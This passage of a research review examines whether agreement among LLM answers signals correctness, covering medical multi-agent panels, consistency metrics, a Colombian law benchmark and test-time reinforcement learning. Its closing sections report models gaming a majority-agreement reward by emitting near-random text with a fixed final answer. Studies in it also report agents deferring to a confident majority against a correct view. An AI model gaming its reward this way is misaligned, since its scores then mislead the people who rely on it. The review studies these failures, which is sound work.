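Without a panel, o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly, which accounts for most of the gap between the panel and the physicians. The panel's cheaper setting added only about four correct diagnoses but cut costs by 69%, while its most accurate setting added about 21. The physicians were generalists and the cases were unusually hard, so their 20% accuracy is weak evidence of how well they diagnose ordinary patients.

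Nori and colleagues report an average gain of 11 percentage points across models from several companies. Better instructions may account for part of the gain, because the models working alone had a minimal prompt. The researchers attribute part of the gain to combining several of a model's responses, which doesn't require a panel.

This panel has an advantage over agents that debate a fixed question because it can collect new evidence. But its doctors must reach a consensus before they commit to a diagnosis, so they also agreed on the diagnoses they got wrong, and a user can't identify which diagnoses to doubt from consensus alone.

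*Collaboration among Multiple Large Language Models for Medical Question Answering* (2025) reports gains on ordinary medical questions. Three models read each other's answers to 305 questions. After two rounds, all three agreed on 82.6% of the questions, up from 50.8%, and each model was more accurate than before. Each model was compared with its own earlier answers, so it could have improved just by following the other two. ClinCamel, one of the three, kept only 23% of its answers when the others disagreed.

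### Simpler methods on the same questions

Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *MedAgentBoard*, compared medical multi-agent systems with single models and with conventional programs that researchers had trained for one task. On multiple-choice questions, they tested four multi-agent systems with 200 questions from each dataset:

| Questions | Best conventional program | Majority vote from one model | Best multi-agent system |
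|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (licensing exam) | 36.6% | 89.9% | 85.3% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 70.4% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| PathVQA (pathology images) | 91.4% | 74.5% | 75.9% |
| VQA-RAD (radiology images) | 89.1% | 69.6% | 77.1% |

The multi-agent systems clearly outperformed the vote only on radiology images. On both sets of image questions, they did far worse than the conventional programs, which had been trained on similar images and questions.

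The pattern was similar in predicting from patients' records whether they would die in hospital. Discussion in the best multi-agent system raised the AUROC from 0.77 for the underlying model to 0.83, but GPT-4o alone reached 0.86 and a specialised conventional program reached 0.94.

Agents were most useful for multi-step data analysis. On one hospital's data, the best multi-agent system correctly completed 5 of 12 modelling tasks, while a single model completed one. The multi-agent systems could run the code they wrote, which may explain much of the difference.

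### Ten ways a discussion can go wrong

Several of the same researchers then examined what agents do during these discussions. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built MedAgentAudit, an audit they later revised. It covers six multi-agent systems and six datasets, three with text questions and three with images. They ran each system with four models on 100 questions from each dataset, for a total of 14,400 cases. All the agents in a discussion ran on the same model.

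In 144 comparisons between a multi-agent system and its model answering alone, the system was more accurate in 57, less accurate in 70 and equally accurate in 17. Over all the questions, the single models averaged 73.7%, and the six systems averaged between 70.2% and 74.3%. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the lack of a general benefit isn't limited to small open models.

To find out what went wrong in the discussions, the researchers used GPT-5.2 to look for failures in 720 transcripts. Two clinical experts sorted its findings into ten types. Two experts then read another 360 transcripts and found no further types. Finally, Gemini 3 Flash checked for these failures at set points in all 14,400 cases, without affecting the discussions.

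| Stage | Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | An agent states something false about the text or image | 16.63% |
| | An agent ignores or misuses the image or text it needs | 4.59% |
| Discussion | The assigned specialists don't fit the question | 22.71% |
| | A "specialist" gives only general medical reasoning | 42.73% |
| | Agents repeat their initial views | 98.42% |
| | Agents leave a conflict unresolved | 9.33% |
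| Decision | An incorrect majority overrides a correct minority | 5.11% |
| | The system trusts a claim because of who made it | 28.76% |
| | The system ignores contradictions between agents' reasons | 5.48% |
| | The system reverses itself without new information | 18.53% |

Each percentage covers only the cases in which the failure could be checked. For example, the figure for unsuitable specialists leaves out systems that don't choose specialists for each question. A case counts as showing the failure even if it happens only once, so longer discussions have more chances to show it.

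The auditor flagged agents that restated an earlier view without adding information or correcting a mistake. An agent can do this when the earlier view is right, so the 98.42% is not an error rate. On MedQA, three of the four models got 93% or 94% of the questions right on their own, so there was often nothing to correct. But agreement in a later round is weak evidence if the agents have only repeated themselves.

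In one case, the agents had to answer a question from a study of 240 patients that found a benefit in only 52. The right answer was "maybe", but the first agents treated the benefit as the answer to the whole question, and a reviewing agent repeated their point instead of correcting it.

The 28.76% is the rate of authority bias, Zhu and colleagues' term for when the system accepts a claim because of an agent's title, or because the claim is long and full of jargon. In a case about a pelvic scan, two specialists chose option A, but the system followed the agent labelled "Radiology" and chose B. Every agent ran on the same model, so the "Radiology" agent had none of the extra training or experience that justifies giving a hospital radiologist's view of a scan more weight.

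When systems combined the agents' views, authority bias appeared in 35% of checks in the first round and 69% by the third. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the bias grows as the discussion continues. However, some of the systems start another round only if the agents still disagree, so the later rounds probably contain harder cases, which could produce the same increase even if the agents behaved no differently.

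The auditor, Gemini 3 Flash, made mistakes. Three clinicians reviewed each of 400 steps, 200 that it had flagged and 200 that it hadn't. By majority, they rejected 48 of the flags and found failures in six of the unflagged steps. If about a quarter of all flags are wrong, the rates for common failures are probably too high. The rates for rare failures could be too high or too low, because missed failures in just 3% of the unflagged steps would add a lot to a small total. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the audited models, so it sometimes evaluated its own discussions.

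#### From a misread image to a unanimous error

In one case, discussion turned a correct answer into a unanimous error. The question was about a pathology image, and the correct option was A. An agent chose A but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp and described the image as a scene from an operation. The agents built on this description in later discussion, and all of them eventually chose B.

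Someone had to compare the agent's description with the image to find the problem, because the agent's first answer was right and only the description was wrong. Neither scoring that answer nor looking at the final vote would have revealed it.

Agents that agree on an answer can also contradict each other in their reasoning. In another case, three specialist agents chose the same option using incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The agent that summarised their views called this a difference in terminology. CARA, the measure of reasoning alignment, is meant to detect such conflicts.

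### What consultation does to a unanimous vote

The audit found that an incorrect majority overrode a correct minority in 5.11% of cases, but that is a share of all cases, including those with no correct minority. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, found that when exactly one of three agents was right at first, the final answer was wrong in 65% to 78% of cases.

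Nguyen and colleagues tested three open models on 1,272 MedQA questions and 2,000 Vietnamese medical questions. In their procedure, three agents with specialist roles analyse a question separately and vote. A coordinator summarises their analyses in a few sentences. Each agent reads the summary and votes again, and a final call to the model chooses the answer.

These are the MedQA results, with the figure before consultation followed by the figure after it:

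| | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a unanimous vote | 81% → 97% | 90% → 96% | 56% → 84% |
| Unanimous answers that were correct | 90% → 85% | 94% → 92% | 80% → 71% |
| Questions with a unanimous wrong answer | 8% → 15% | 5% → 8% | 11% → 24% |
| AUROC of agreement | 0.69 → 0.54 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.67 → 0.57 |

After consultation, agreement among the agents distinguished right answers from wrong ones little better than chance. The agents were unanimous on many more questions than before but not much more accurate. On MedQA, a majority vote over five separate samples from one model was 0.9 to 4.4 points more accurate than consultation, though the difference for Llama-3.3-70B was within the margin of error. On the Vietnamese questions, the two methods were about equally accurate.

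A unanimous final vote was less reliable when the agents had initially disagreed. When all three agents agreed from the start and still agreed at the end, 81% to 94% of the MedQA answers were correct. When the first vote was two to one and the agents became unanimous later, only 58% to 63% were correct.

This happened because agents gave up right answers almost as often as wrong ones. Across both sets of questions, a lone dissenter switched to the majority's answer 59% to 72% of the time when the dissenter was right, and 63% to 78% of the time when the dissenter was wrong.

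Nguyen and colleagues used a simulation to test whether the rise in agreement alone made the signal useless. When simulated dissenters switched at the same rate whether they were right or wrong, the AUROC was 0.54 to 0.57. When only the wrong ones switched, it was 0.61 to 0.68, even though the agents were unanimous about as often. Discussion can therefore increase agreement and keep the signal, but only if agents are better at recognising which answers to give up.

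In the main experiment, the agents saw at most the first 500 characters of each other's analyses. On the Vietnamese questions, the researchers also let Qwen agents read each other's full analyses, and in a separate test they used three different models. In both tests, agreement became a much weaker sign that an answer was correct. Qwen's reasoning mode was off, so the results may not hold for stronger models that reason at length.

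The first vote is still useful for deciding which answers to trust. Suppose a hospital lets the Qwen system answer 80% of MedQA questions and sends the rest to a doctor. If the hospital chooses the questions at random, the system gets 16.7% of its answers wrong. Choosing by agreement after consultation lowers the error rate only to 15.5%, while choosing by agreement before consultation lowers it to 10.2%.

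Skipping the consultation when the first vote is unanimous can also save money. When Nguyen and colleagues did this, the average number of calls per question fell from nine to between 4.5 and seven, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the full procedure.

### What a doctor sees

A doctor who sees only the final three-to-nothing vote can't tell whether the agents agreed from the start. Agreement could also make a doctor less careful. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Rosenbacke and colleagues (2024) on false confirmation, in which an AI recommendation leads clinicians to endorse flawed reasoning. Five agreeing agents would plausibly be more persuasive than one model. We can't tell from the audit how large that effect is, because its clinicians judged transcripts and didn't use the systems to make decisions about patients.

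Zhu and colleagues recommend that doctors treat a unanimous answer as a preliminary hypothesis. They want systems to show the votes, the dissenting reasons, any changes between rounds and the evidence behind each claim. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest a simpler warning, which is to show whether any agent changed its vote. This was nearly as good a sign of an error as disagreement in the first vote, and a system that records both votes needs no other data to display it.

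### Consistent models and repeated mistakes

A single model can also look reliable because it agrees with itself. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested how consistently ten models judged their own output, using 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule and heart attack. They compared the models' consistency on medical concepts with how often the models repeated errors from a collection that physicians had confirmed.

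Each of their 440 observations covers one model and one medical concept. Let *v* be the share of the concept's known mistakes that the model repeats, *a* its accuracy on related MedQA questions and *c* its consistency, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They fitted the equation

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = β₀ + β₁*a* + β₂*c*

The estimate for β₂ was 1.116. By this estimate, if two models have the same exam accuracy and one scores 0.2 higher on consistency, that model has about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. If the less consistent model repeated 40% of the known mistakes, the other would be expected to repeat about 45%.

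The result is weaker than it sounds because most of the variation in consistency was between models, so the 440 observations are closer to ten independent ones. When Mancoridis and Hitzig allowed for this, the *p*-value rose from below 0.000001 to 0.036, and such corrections are unreliable with only ten groups. If ten models showed a correlation of 0.6 between two scores, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89, which includes zero.

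The ten models come from a few companies and also differ in many ways besides consistency. One possible explanation is a tendency to say yes. In most of the tests, a model counts as consistent if it answers "yes" when asked whether its output fits the description in its original instructions. A model that readily says yes would therefore score well, and it might also readily accept a mistaken medical claim. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate this tendency from consistency.

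Leaving out one of the twelve tests also weakened the relationship substantially. That test asks a model to give a correct answer with an incomplete reason and then to judge the result. It may have a real connection to the known mistakes, because some of them involve incomplete advice, such as telling a patient roughly the right thing but omitting when to seek urgent care.

The relationship disappeared when the analysis compared each model only with itself, and β₂ fell to 0.147, with a standard error of 0.334. A hospital that has already chosen a model therefore can't use these scores to find the medical topics on which the model is most likely to repeat a known mistake. The study gives good reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone, but it doesn't establish that making a model more consistent would make it more dangerous.

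### Shared mistakes about Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports a survey of 3,152 employees of Colombia's judiciary, which found that about one in three had used AI systems. The paper also tests how far such systems can be trusted, using 1,042 questions across ten areas of law. Legal experts reviewed the questions, and the models had no internet access.

On the 305 multiple-choice questions, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Random picks would match a third of the time. It isn't clear whether the 87% is the rate at which pairs of models matched or the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. Questions that only one model failed would inflate the second measure, because they would count as full agreement.

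The 15-model vote had an accuracy of 0.843, compared with 0.905 for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference of 19 questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the vote often failed to pick it.

The benchmark paper's conclusion that majority voting doesn't help is too strong. The 15 models averaged about 0.75, and the vote beat 11 of them, so it would usually have done better than a model chosen at random.

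Some shared mistakes came from missing information. Several of the hardest questions referred to a government resolution that the models had not received, and another depended on a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling that was probably too recent to be in their training data. Asking more models can't make up for a document that none of them has, but a lawyer could supply it. At least one difficult question was faulty because one of its options gave a figure as "thirty percent (10%)".

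These results concern agreement between different models. The researchers set the temperature to 0 to make the answers repeatable, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often one model would change its legal advice if a client asked the same question again.

### What exam questions leave out

An exam question supplies the relevant facts and guarantees that one of the options is right. *A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications* points out that such questions miss much of what makes clinical work difficult, including ambiguity, incomplete information and changes in a patient over time. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* describes earlier studies in which models did well on licensing questions but less well in simulated clinical situations and when making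 recommendations for real emergency room patients.

The Colombian benchmark allows a more direct comparison, because the same models also wrote free-text answers to 737 questions. A program scored each answer from 0 to 1, mostly by whether its facts matched those in an expert's answer. No model averaged more than 0.45. This score isn't the share of answers that were correct, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.905 on the multiple-choice questions. But only 6% of answers scored above 0.7, and 39% scored below 0.3.

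The multiple-choice questions were still useful for choosing a model, because the order of the models was nearly the same on both kinds of question, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Models that addressed the question more closely tended to give less correct answers, with a rank correlation of −0.46.

For a subset of 350 questions, a second judge model checked the laws and rulings that the models cited. About half were correct, and the rest either were the wrong ones or didn't exist. Two models could therefore give a client the same advice while citing laws that don't support it, and a vote on the advice alone would count them as agreeing.

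## Reporting consistency beside accuracy

Separate figures for accuracy and consistency don't show how many of a model's consistent answers are correct. Suppose two models each get 70% of questions right by majority vote and answer 80% of questions consistently. One could be consistently right on 70% and consistently wrong on 10%, with mixed answers and a wrong majority on the other 20%. The other could be consistently right on 50% and consistently wrong on 30%, with mixed answers and a right majority on the other 20%. Repeating the questions would produce mixed answers on two thirds of the questions the first model gets wrong, but on none of those the second gets wrong.

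### Four groups of questions

A report can show the overlap by sorting questions into four groups. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, do this in the conference version of their study of small open models. They again counted a question as consistent if at least nine of ten answers matched. These are some of their results on MedQA:

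| Model and temperature | Consistent, right | Mixed, right | Mixed, wrong | Consistent, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medllama3-v20, 0.3 | 71% | 2% | 2% | 24% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, 0.3 | 66% | 7% | 5% | 23% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, 0.7 | 47% | 25% | 15% | 13% |
| medalpaca-7b, 0.3 | 14% | 18% | 32% | 35% |

A mixed question counts as right if the correct answer got the most votes or tied for the most. As in the earlier ten-question example, repeating the questions identifies the mixed ones but not those the model consistently gets wrong.

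Pinhanez and colleagues summarize consistency and accuracy with the share of questions a model answers consistently and the share of those consistent answers that are right. At a temperature of 0.3, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B answered 88% of questions consistently, and 74% of those answers were right. At 0.7, it answered 60% consistently, and 79% of those were right. Most of the small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, answered between 50% and 85% of questions consistently at their best temperature. Three models with 50 to 80 billion parameters, tested only on general knowledge, reached 96% to 99%.

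A higher temperature was a stricter test for one of the larger models, Qwen2.5-72B. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 left the model's average accuracy at about 82% but reduced its consistent errors from 15% of questions to 10%.

The nine-of-ten rule is better at showing that a model is inconsistent than at showing that it is consistent. Pinhanez and colleagues chose it because a model with a 99% chance of giving a particular answer would almost always pass. But a model with an 80% chance would pass 38% of the time, and one with a 90% chance would pass 74% of the time.

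### Accuracy at a minimum level of consistency

IBM's Consistency-Accuracy Toolkit combines the two measures differently. In *CAT*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2026) ask each question in several versions that should all have the same answer. A question's response consistency is the share of its versions that the model gets right. Minimum-consistency accuracy is the share of questions whose response consistency is at least some threshold *c*.

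Suppose a researcher asks four questions in ten versions each:

| Question | Right answers out of ten | Passes at 0.5 | Passes at 0.8 | Passes at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | 5 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | 0 | No | No | No |
| Minimum-consistency accuracy | | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The average accuracy is 23/40, or 0.575. Majority-vote accuracy is 0.75 if the five wrong answers to the third question are split between options. If they are all the same, the vote is tied and the score depends on how the researcher breaks ties.

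The figure that matters depends on how people will use the model. Average accuracy measures how often a user who asks once can expect a right answer. Majority-vote accuracy measures the same for a system that asks ten times and takes the most common answer. Accuracy at a threshold of 1.0 is relevant when the model must answer every version of a question correctly, for example because customers will phrase it in different ways.

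Response consistency counts only right answers, so the fourth question scores 0 whether the model made the same mistake ten times or ten different mistakes. A user who relied on agreement would trust the repeated mistake but would have reason to doubt ten different answers. A report therefore needs the agreement rate as well.

#### What the single index adds

Plotting minimum-consistency accuracy against the threshold gives a curve that falls as the threshold rises. Cavalin and colleagues summarise it in the Consistency-Oriented Robustness Estimate, or CORE:

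CORE = (area under the curve) × (similarity to a perfect model's curve)

A perfect model's curve is a flat line at 1. Dynamic time warping measures how similar two curves are, and can stretch one sideways to line it up with the other.

The index adds little to average accuracy. A question answered correctly in eight of its ten versions counts towards the curve at every threshold up to 0.8, so it adds 0.8 to the total, which is then divided by the number of questions. The area under the curve is therefore the average accuracy. Stretching makes no difference when one of the curves is flat, so the similarity is also close to the average accuracy. CORE is then roughly the square of average accuracy, or about 0.33 in the example.

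In the published scores, every model's CORE is within about 0.02 of its squared average accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. On the fourth, a set of school science questions, CORE is up to 0.09 higher than the squared average. The steady and variable models in the earlier ten-question example would both have a CORE of about 0.36, although their accuracy at a threshold of 1.0 is 0.6 and 0.2 respectively, so the curve, or two or three points from it, is more informative than the index.

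#### Results on medical models

Cavalin and colleagues put the options of 1,273 five-option MedQA questions in ten different orders and used greedy decoding. They tested four small medical models and the general models from which developers had made them. These are the results for six of the eight:

| Model | Average accuracy | Majority vote | Right in all ten orders | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
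| medllama3-v20 | 68.0% | 72.0% | 40.4% | 0.452 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 65.9% | 72.1% | 33.2% | 0.424 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56.8% | 57.8% | 39.0% | 0.318 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.2% | 54.0% | 26.9% | 0.254 |
| BioMistral-7B | 33.8% | 40.1% | 3.4% | 0.107 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 33.8% | 37.5% | 4.9% | 0.100 |
| Random guessing | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 0.023 |

Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B is a medical version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The medical training raised average accuracy by nine points, but the share of questions the model answered correctly ten times fell by six points. The medical model's CORE score is still much higher than the original's, so CORE alone doesn't show this drop.

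Consistency looks much better when a question is repeated unchanged. In Pinhanez and colleagues' repeated runs, medllama3-v20 was consistently right on 71% of MedQA questions, compared with 40.4% in the reordering test. This gap overstates the effect of reordering, because the repeated runs required only nine right answers out of ten and the reordering test required all ten. Even so, a consistency figure means little without a description of what changed between answers.

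All eight models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. They also had to answer with a letter before explaining, so they couldn't reason through the question first.

### More questions or more repeats

With money for 1,000 answers, a researcher could ask 1,000 questions once or 200 questions five times. For measuring accuracy, more questions are better. Let *n* be the number of questions, *r* the number of answers to each and *p* the average accuracy. Let ρ be the correlation between being right on one answer to a question and being right on another answer to it. The variance of the measured accuracy is

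*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*r* − 1)ρ) / (*nr*)

At an accuracy of 60% and a ρ of 0.7, asking 1,000 questions once each gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Asking 200 questions five times each gives a margin of about 6 points, because those 1,000 answers estimate accuracy only as precisely as 263 independent answers would.

If no more questions are available, repeating the existing ones helps a little. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations (ρ) of 0.59 to 0.95 on programming tasks. Even unlimited repeats can narrow the margin of error only to √ρ times its size with a single answer per question, a reduction of 23% at the lowest correlation and less than 3% at the highest.

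*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that, on a fixed budget for MMLU, asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding questions until they ran out and then adding new wordings of the prompt. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, also gives priority to more questions, and it recommends at least three wordings of each so that the uncertainty interval reflects how much the wording matters.

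Related questions cause the same problem as repeats. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) gives the example of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark that takes all its tasks from 12 software projects. A model that struggles with one project may fail many of its tasks, so the benchmark has fewer independent tests than tasks.

A researcher can also choose which questions to repeat. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divided 1,100 answers between new programming tasks and repeats of selected ones. For 15 of 16 model configurations, their intervals were narrower on average than those from random sampling, with a median reduction in width of 31%.

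Measuring consistency requires asking the same question more than once. With 1,000 answers, a sensible compromise is to ask 550 questions once and then ask 50 of them, chosen at random, another nine times each. The first answers to all 550 questions estimate accuracy with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and the answers to the 50 repeated questions estimate the agreement rate.

### Using disagreement to find problems

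Asking a question repeatedly can reveal that a model's answers are unstable, but a few repeats will miss many unstable questions. If a model gives its most common answer 80% of the time, three answers will all match it 51% of the time, five will 33% of the time, and ten will 11% of the time. When answers disagree, the cause still needs investigation, because the model may lack the information needed to answer or the question may be ambiguous.

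Researchers can also use agreement among a model's answers to decide which questions to sample further, as in Ding's early-stopping simulation. Passing questions with conflicting answers to a more expensive model is less dependable, as Ding's routing test showed.

Sending questions with mixed answers to a person is more promising, but it can take a lot of that person's time. At a temperature of 0.7, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B gave mixed answers to 40 of every 100 MedQA questions. A doctor who reviewed all 40 would find 15 with a wrong majority answer. Another 13 wrong answers would go unreviewed because the model was consistent on them. If the doctor instead reviewed 40 questions chosen at random, about 17 wrong answers would go unreviewed, so choosing by agreement catches about four more errors per 100 questions.

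#### Finding errors in the answer key

When several strong models agree on an answer that the key marks wrong, the key may be at fault. This is less likely the more mistakes the models share. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 30 of them. Four models all give the correct answer to 21 of those 30. If they also share a wrong answer on 2% of the other 970 questions, a reviewer who checks every question where the models agree with each other but not with the key will check about 40 questions to find the 21 key errors. If they share a wrong answer on 10%, the reviewer will check 118 questions to find the same 21.

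How often models agree on an answer marked wrong varies widely by subject. In Liu's test, four models did so on only two MATH-500 problems (0.4%), but on 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions. Checking the two MATH-500 problems would take about an hour, while checking the MMLU-Pro questions would be a large project.

The models' answers can only suggest which entries in the answer key to check. A reviewer who changed the key to match them would count the models' shared errors as correct. Checking only the questions where the models' answers differ from the key also biases the result, because each correction raises the models' scores. It misses questions where the models give the same wrong answer as the key, perhaps because that answer was in their training data. Checking a random sample of the other questions would show how common those cases are.

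### What a report should include

A reader needs a few more figures to interpret an agreement rate:

- **The error rate at high agreement, and how many questions it covers.** Ding's GPT-4.1 was wrong on nearly half of its high-agreement GPQA answers.
- **The chance level.** On a five-option question in ten versions, random guessing gets at least two right 62% of the time and at least five right 3% of the time. A minimum-consistency accuracy of 60% is therefore worthless at a threshold of 0.2 and impressive at 0.5.
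- **Unanswered and undecided cases.** Empty replies, unreadable answers and ties can lower accuracy or disappear from the total, so the report should count them and say how it scored them.
- **The sampling settings.** These include the exact model version, temperature, number of samples, prompt, order of options and whether reasoning was on.
- **Intervals computed over questions.** Ten answers to one question are not ten independent tests.

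In the four-question example, treating the 40 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.08 for the average accuracy of 0.575. The right method is to average the answers to each question first, which gives 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, and then divide the standard deviation of those four numbers by the square root of four. This gives a standard error of 0.22.

With so few questions, even that figure is rough. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* cites work by Bowyer and colleagues (2025) showing that the usual confidence interval formulas fail on small benchmarks. Scores based on reasoning traces, such as CARA, measure something else and should have their own column.

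### When agreement becomes the training target

Since agreement among a model's answers often accompanies accuracy and can be measured without an answer key, researchers have tried training models to answer more consistently. They use reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each question and took the most common one as the label. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the label and 0 if it didn't. They trained the model on the benchmark's own questions without using the answer key.

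The method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but accuracy on GPQA slipped from 29.1% to 27.7%. Part of the gain probably comes from things that ordinary training also teaches. Zuo and colleagues raised the untuned Qwen2.5-7B from 60.5% to 80.5% on MATH-500. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the version already trained to follow instructions, and accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 81.0%.

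#### How the gains turn into collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for longer. At first, rewarding the majority answer worked about as well as rewarding the correct one. On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy on separate test problems peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

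A model that always gives the same answer earns the highest possible reward, because it always agrees with itself. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training before the model collapses into this behaviour, but knowing when to stop requires some questions with known answers.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse how the reward concentrates a model's answers to a single question. An idealised update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor, whether or not that answer is correct. If the factor is 2, and a wrong answer starts with 40% of the probability while the right one has 30%, then after three updates the wrong answer has 84% and the right one has 8%. Real updates are smaller but push in the same direction.

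They also tested the reward on Qwen3-1.7B with many settings, nearly all of which eventually lowered accuracy. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Training on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable for the 600 steps they ran, while training on 512 or more did not.

When answers are rewarded for matching the majority, a common training method penalizes the last dissenting answers heavily. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 31 of 32 answers agree, each of the 31 gets a score of 0.18 and the other gets −5.6, so training strongly discourages that answer even if it is correct. *JURY-RL* (2026) identifies this imbalance as a reason why majority rewards are brittle.

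#### Damage that the average hides

Lin and colleagues tracked individual problems while training three models. By their classification, 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved, while accuracy fell on 21.6%. In the worst case they describe, Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of problems and 0.2% were newly solved, yet overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Bahuguna found the same pattern in voting, but training makes the losses part of the model.

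Researchers found that they could get warning of a drop in accuracy, without an answer key, by tracking how often a question's majority answer changed between training steps. This rate rose early and then fell as the model settled on its answers, and accuracy dropped only afterward. Giving less weight to questions at risk, among other changes, raised Llama's average on four mathematics benchmarks to 29.2%, from 24.1% with the ordinary method.

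Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, scored models at the end of training instead of at their best point. That is the fairer test, since someone without an answer key can't tell which point was best. These are their results for Zuo and colleagues' method:

| Model | MATH-500, before → after | MMLU-Pro mathematics, before → after |
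|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.7% → 62.3% | 39.5% → 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% → 70.9% | 53.6% → 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0% → 79.5% | 72.4% → 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 73.2% → 77.9% | 55.2% → 65.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.3% → 57.4% | 43.5% → collapsed |

Every model improved on MATH-500, but three of the five got worse on MMLU-Pro. Wrong answers are more likely to match on multiple-choice questions, which could explain the difference. The MMLU-Pro set was also nearly three times as large, and He and colleagues found that larger sets were more likely to cause collapse.

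Whether majority rewards help also depends on the model's earlier training. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that these rewards helped only models already specialised in mathematics. A general Qwen model trained on science questions improved for a while and collapsed after 500 steps. Llama-3.2-3B did benefit from majority rewards if the researchers first trained it on worked examples of reasoning.

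#### Why wrong labels do less harm than expected

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain why rewarding majority answers can teach a model something beyond what a vote already gives. Each training step combines weight changes from hundreds of questions. In the models they measured, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Correct labels tend to move the weights in a shared direction, while the changes from wrong labels point in unrelated directions and largely cancel out.

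To test this, they corrupted correct rewards in two ways and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting update and the uncorrupted one. Flipping 20% of rewards at random left the similarity at about 1. Flipping 20% by a common rule based on answer length lowered it to 0.29, and flipping 31% this way made it slightly negative. A misconception that affects many questions could do similar damage, because its errors would all push the update in the same direction.

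The benefit carried over to new problems. Of 66 difficult test problems on which Qwen3-4B's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps. Lin and colleagues' figure of 0.7% is much lower, but they counted problems in the training set, where the method can repeatedly reward the same wrong answer.

In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, rewards based on the majority answer raised majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, but rewards based on the answer key raised it further, to 84.5%.

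#### Adding an outside check

Some researchers keep the majority vote but add an external check. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs tools to check answers before choosing the label. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 20.8% accuracy with this method, compared with 15.8% with majority labels alone. *JURY-RL* uses the vote to propose an answer and a formal proof to confirm it. Both methods apply only to subjects in which a computer can check the work, which excludes most medical and legal questions.
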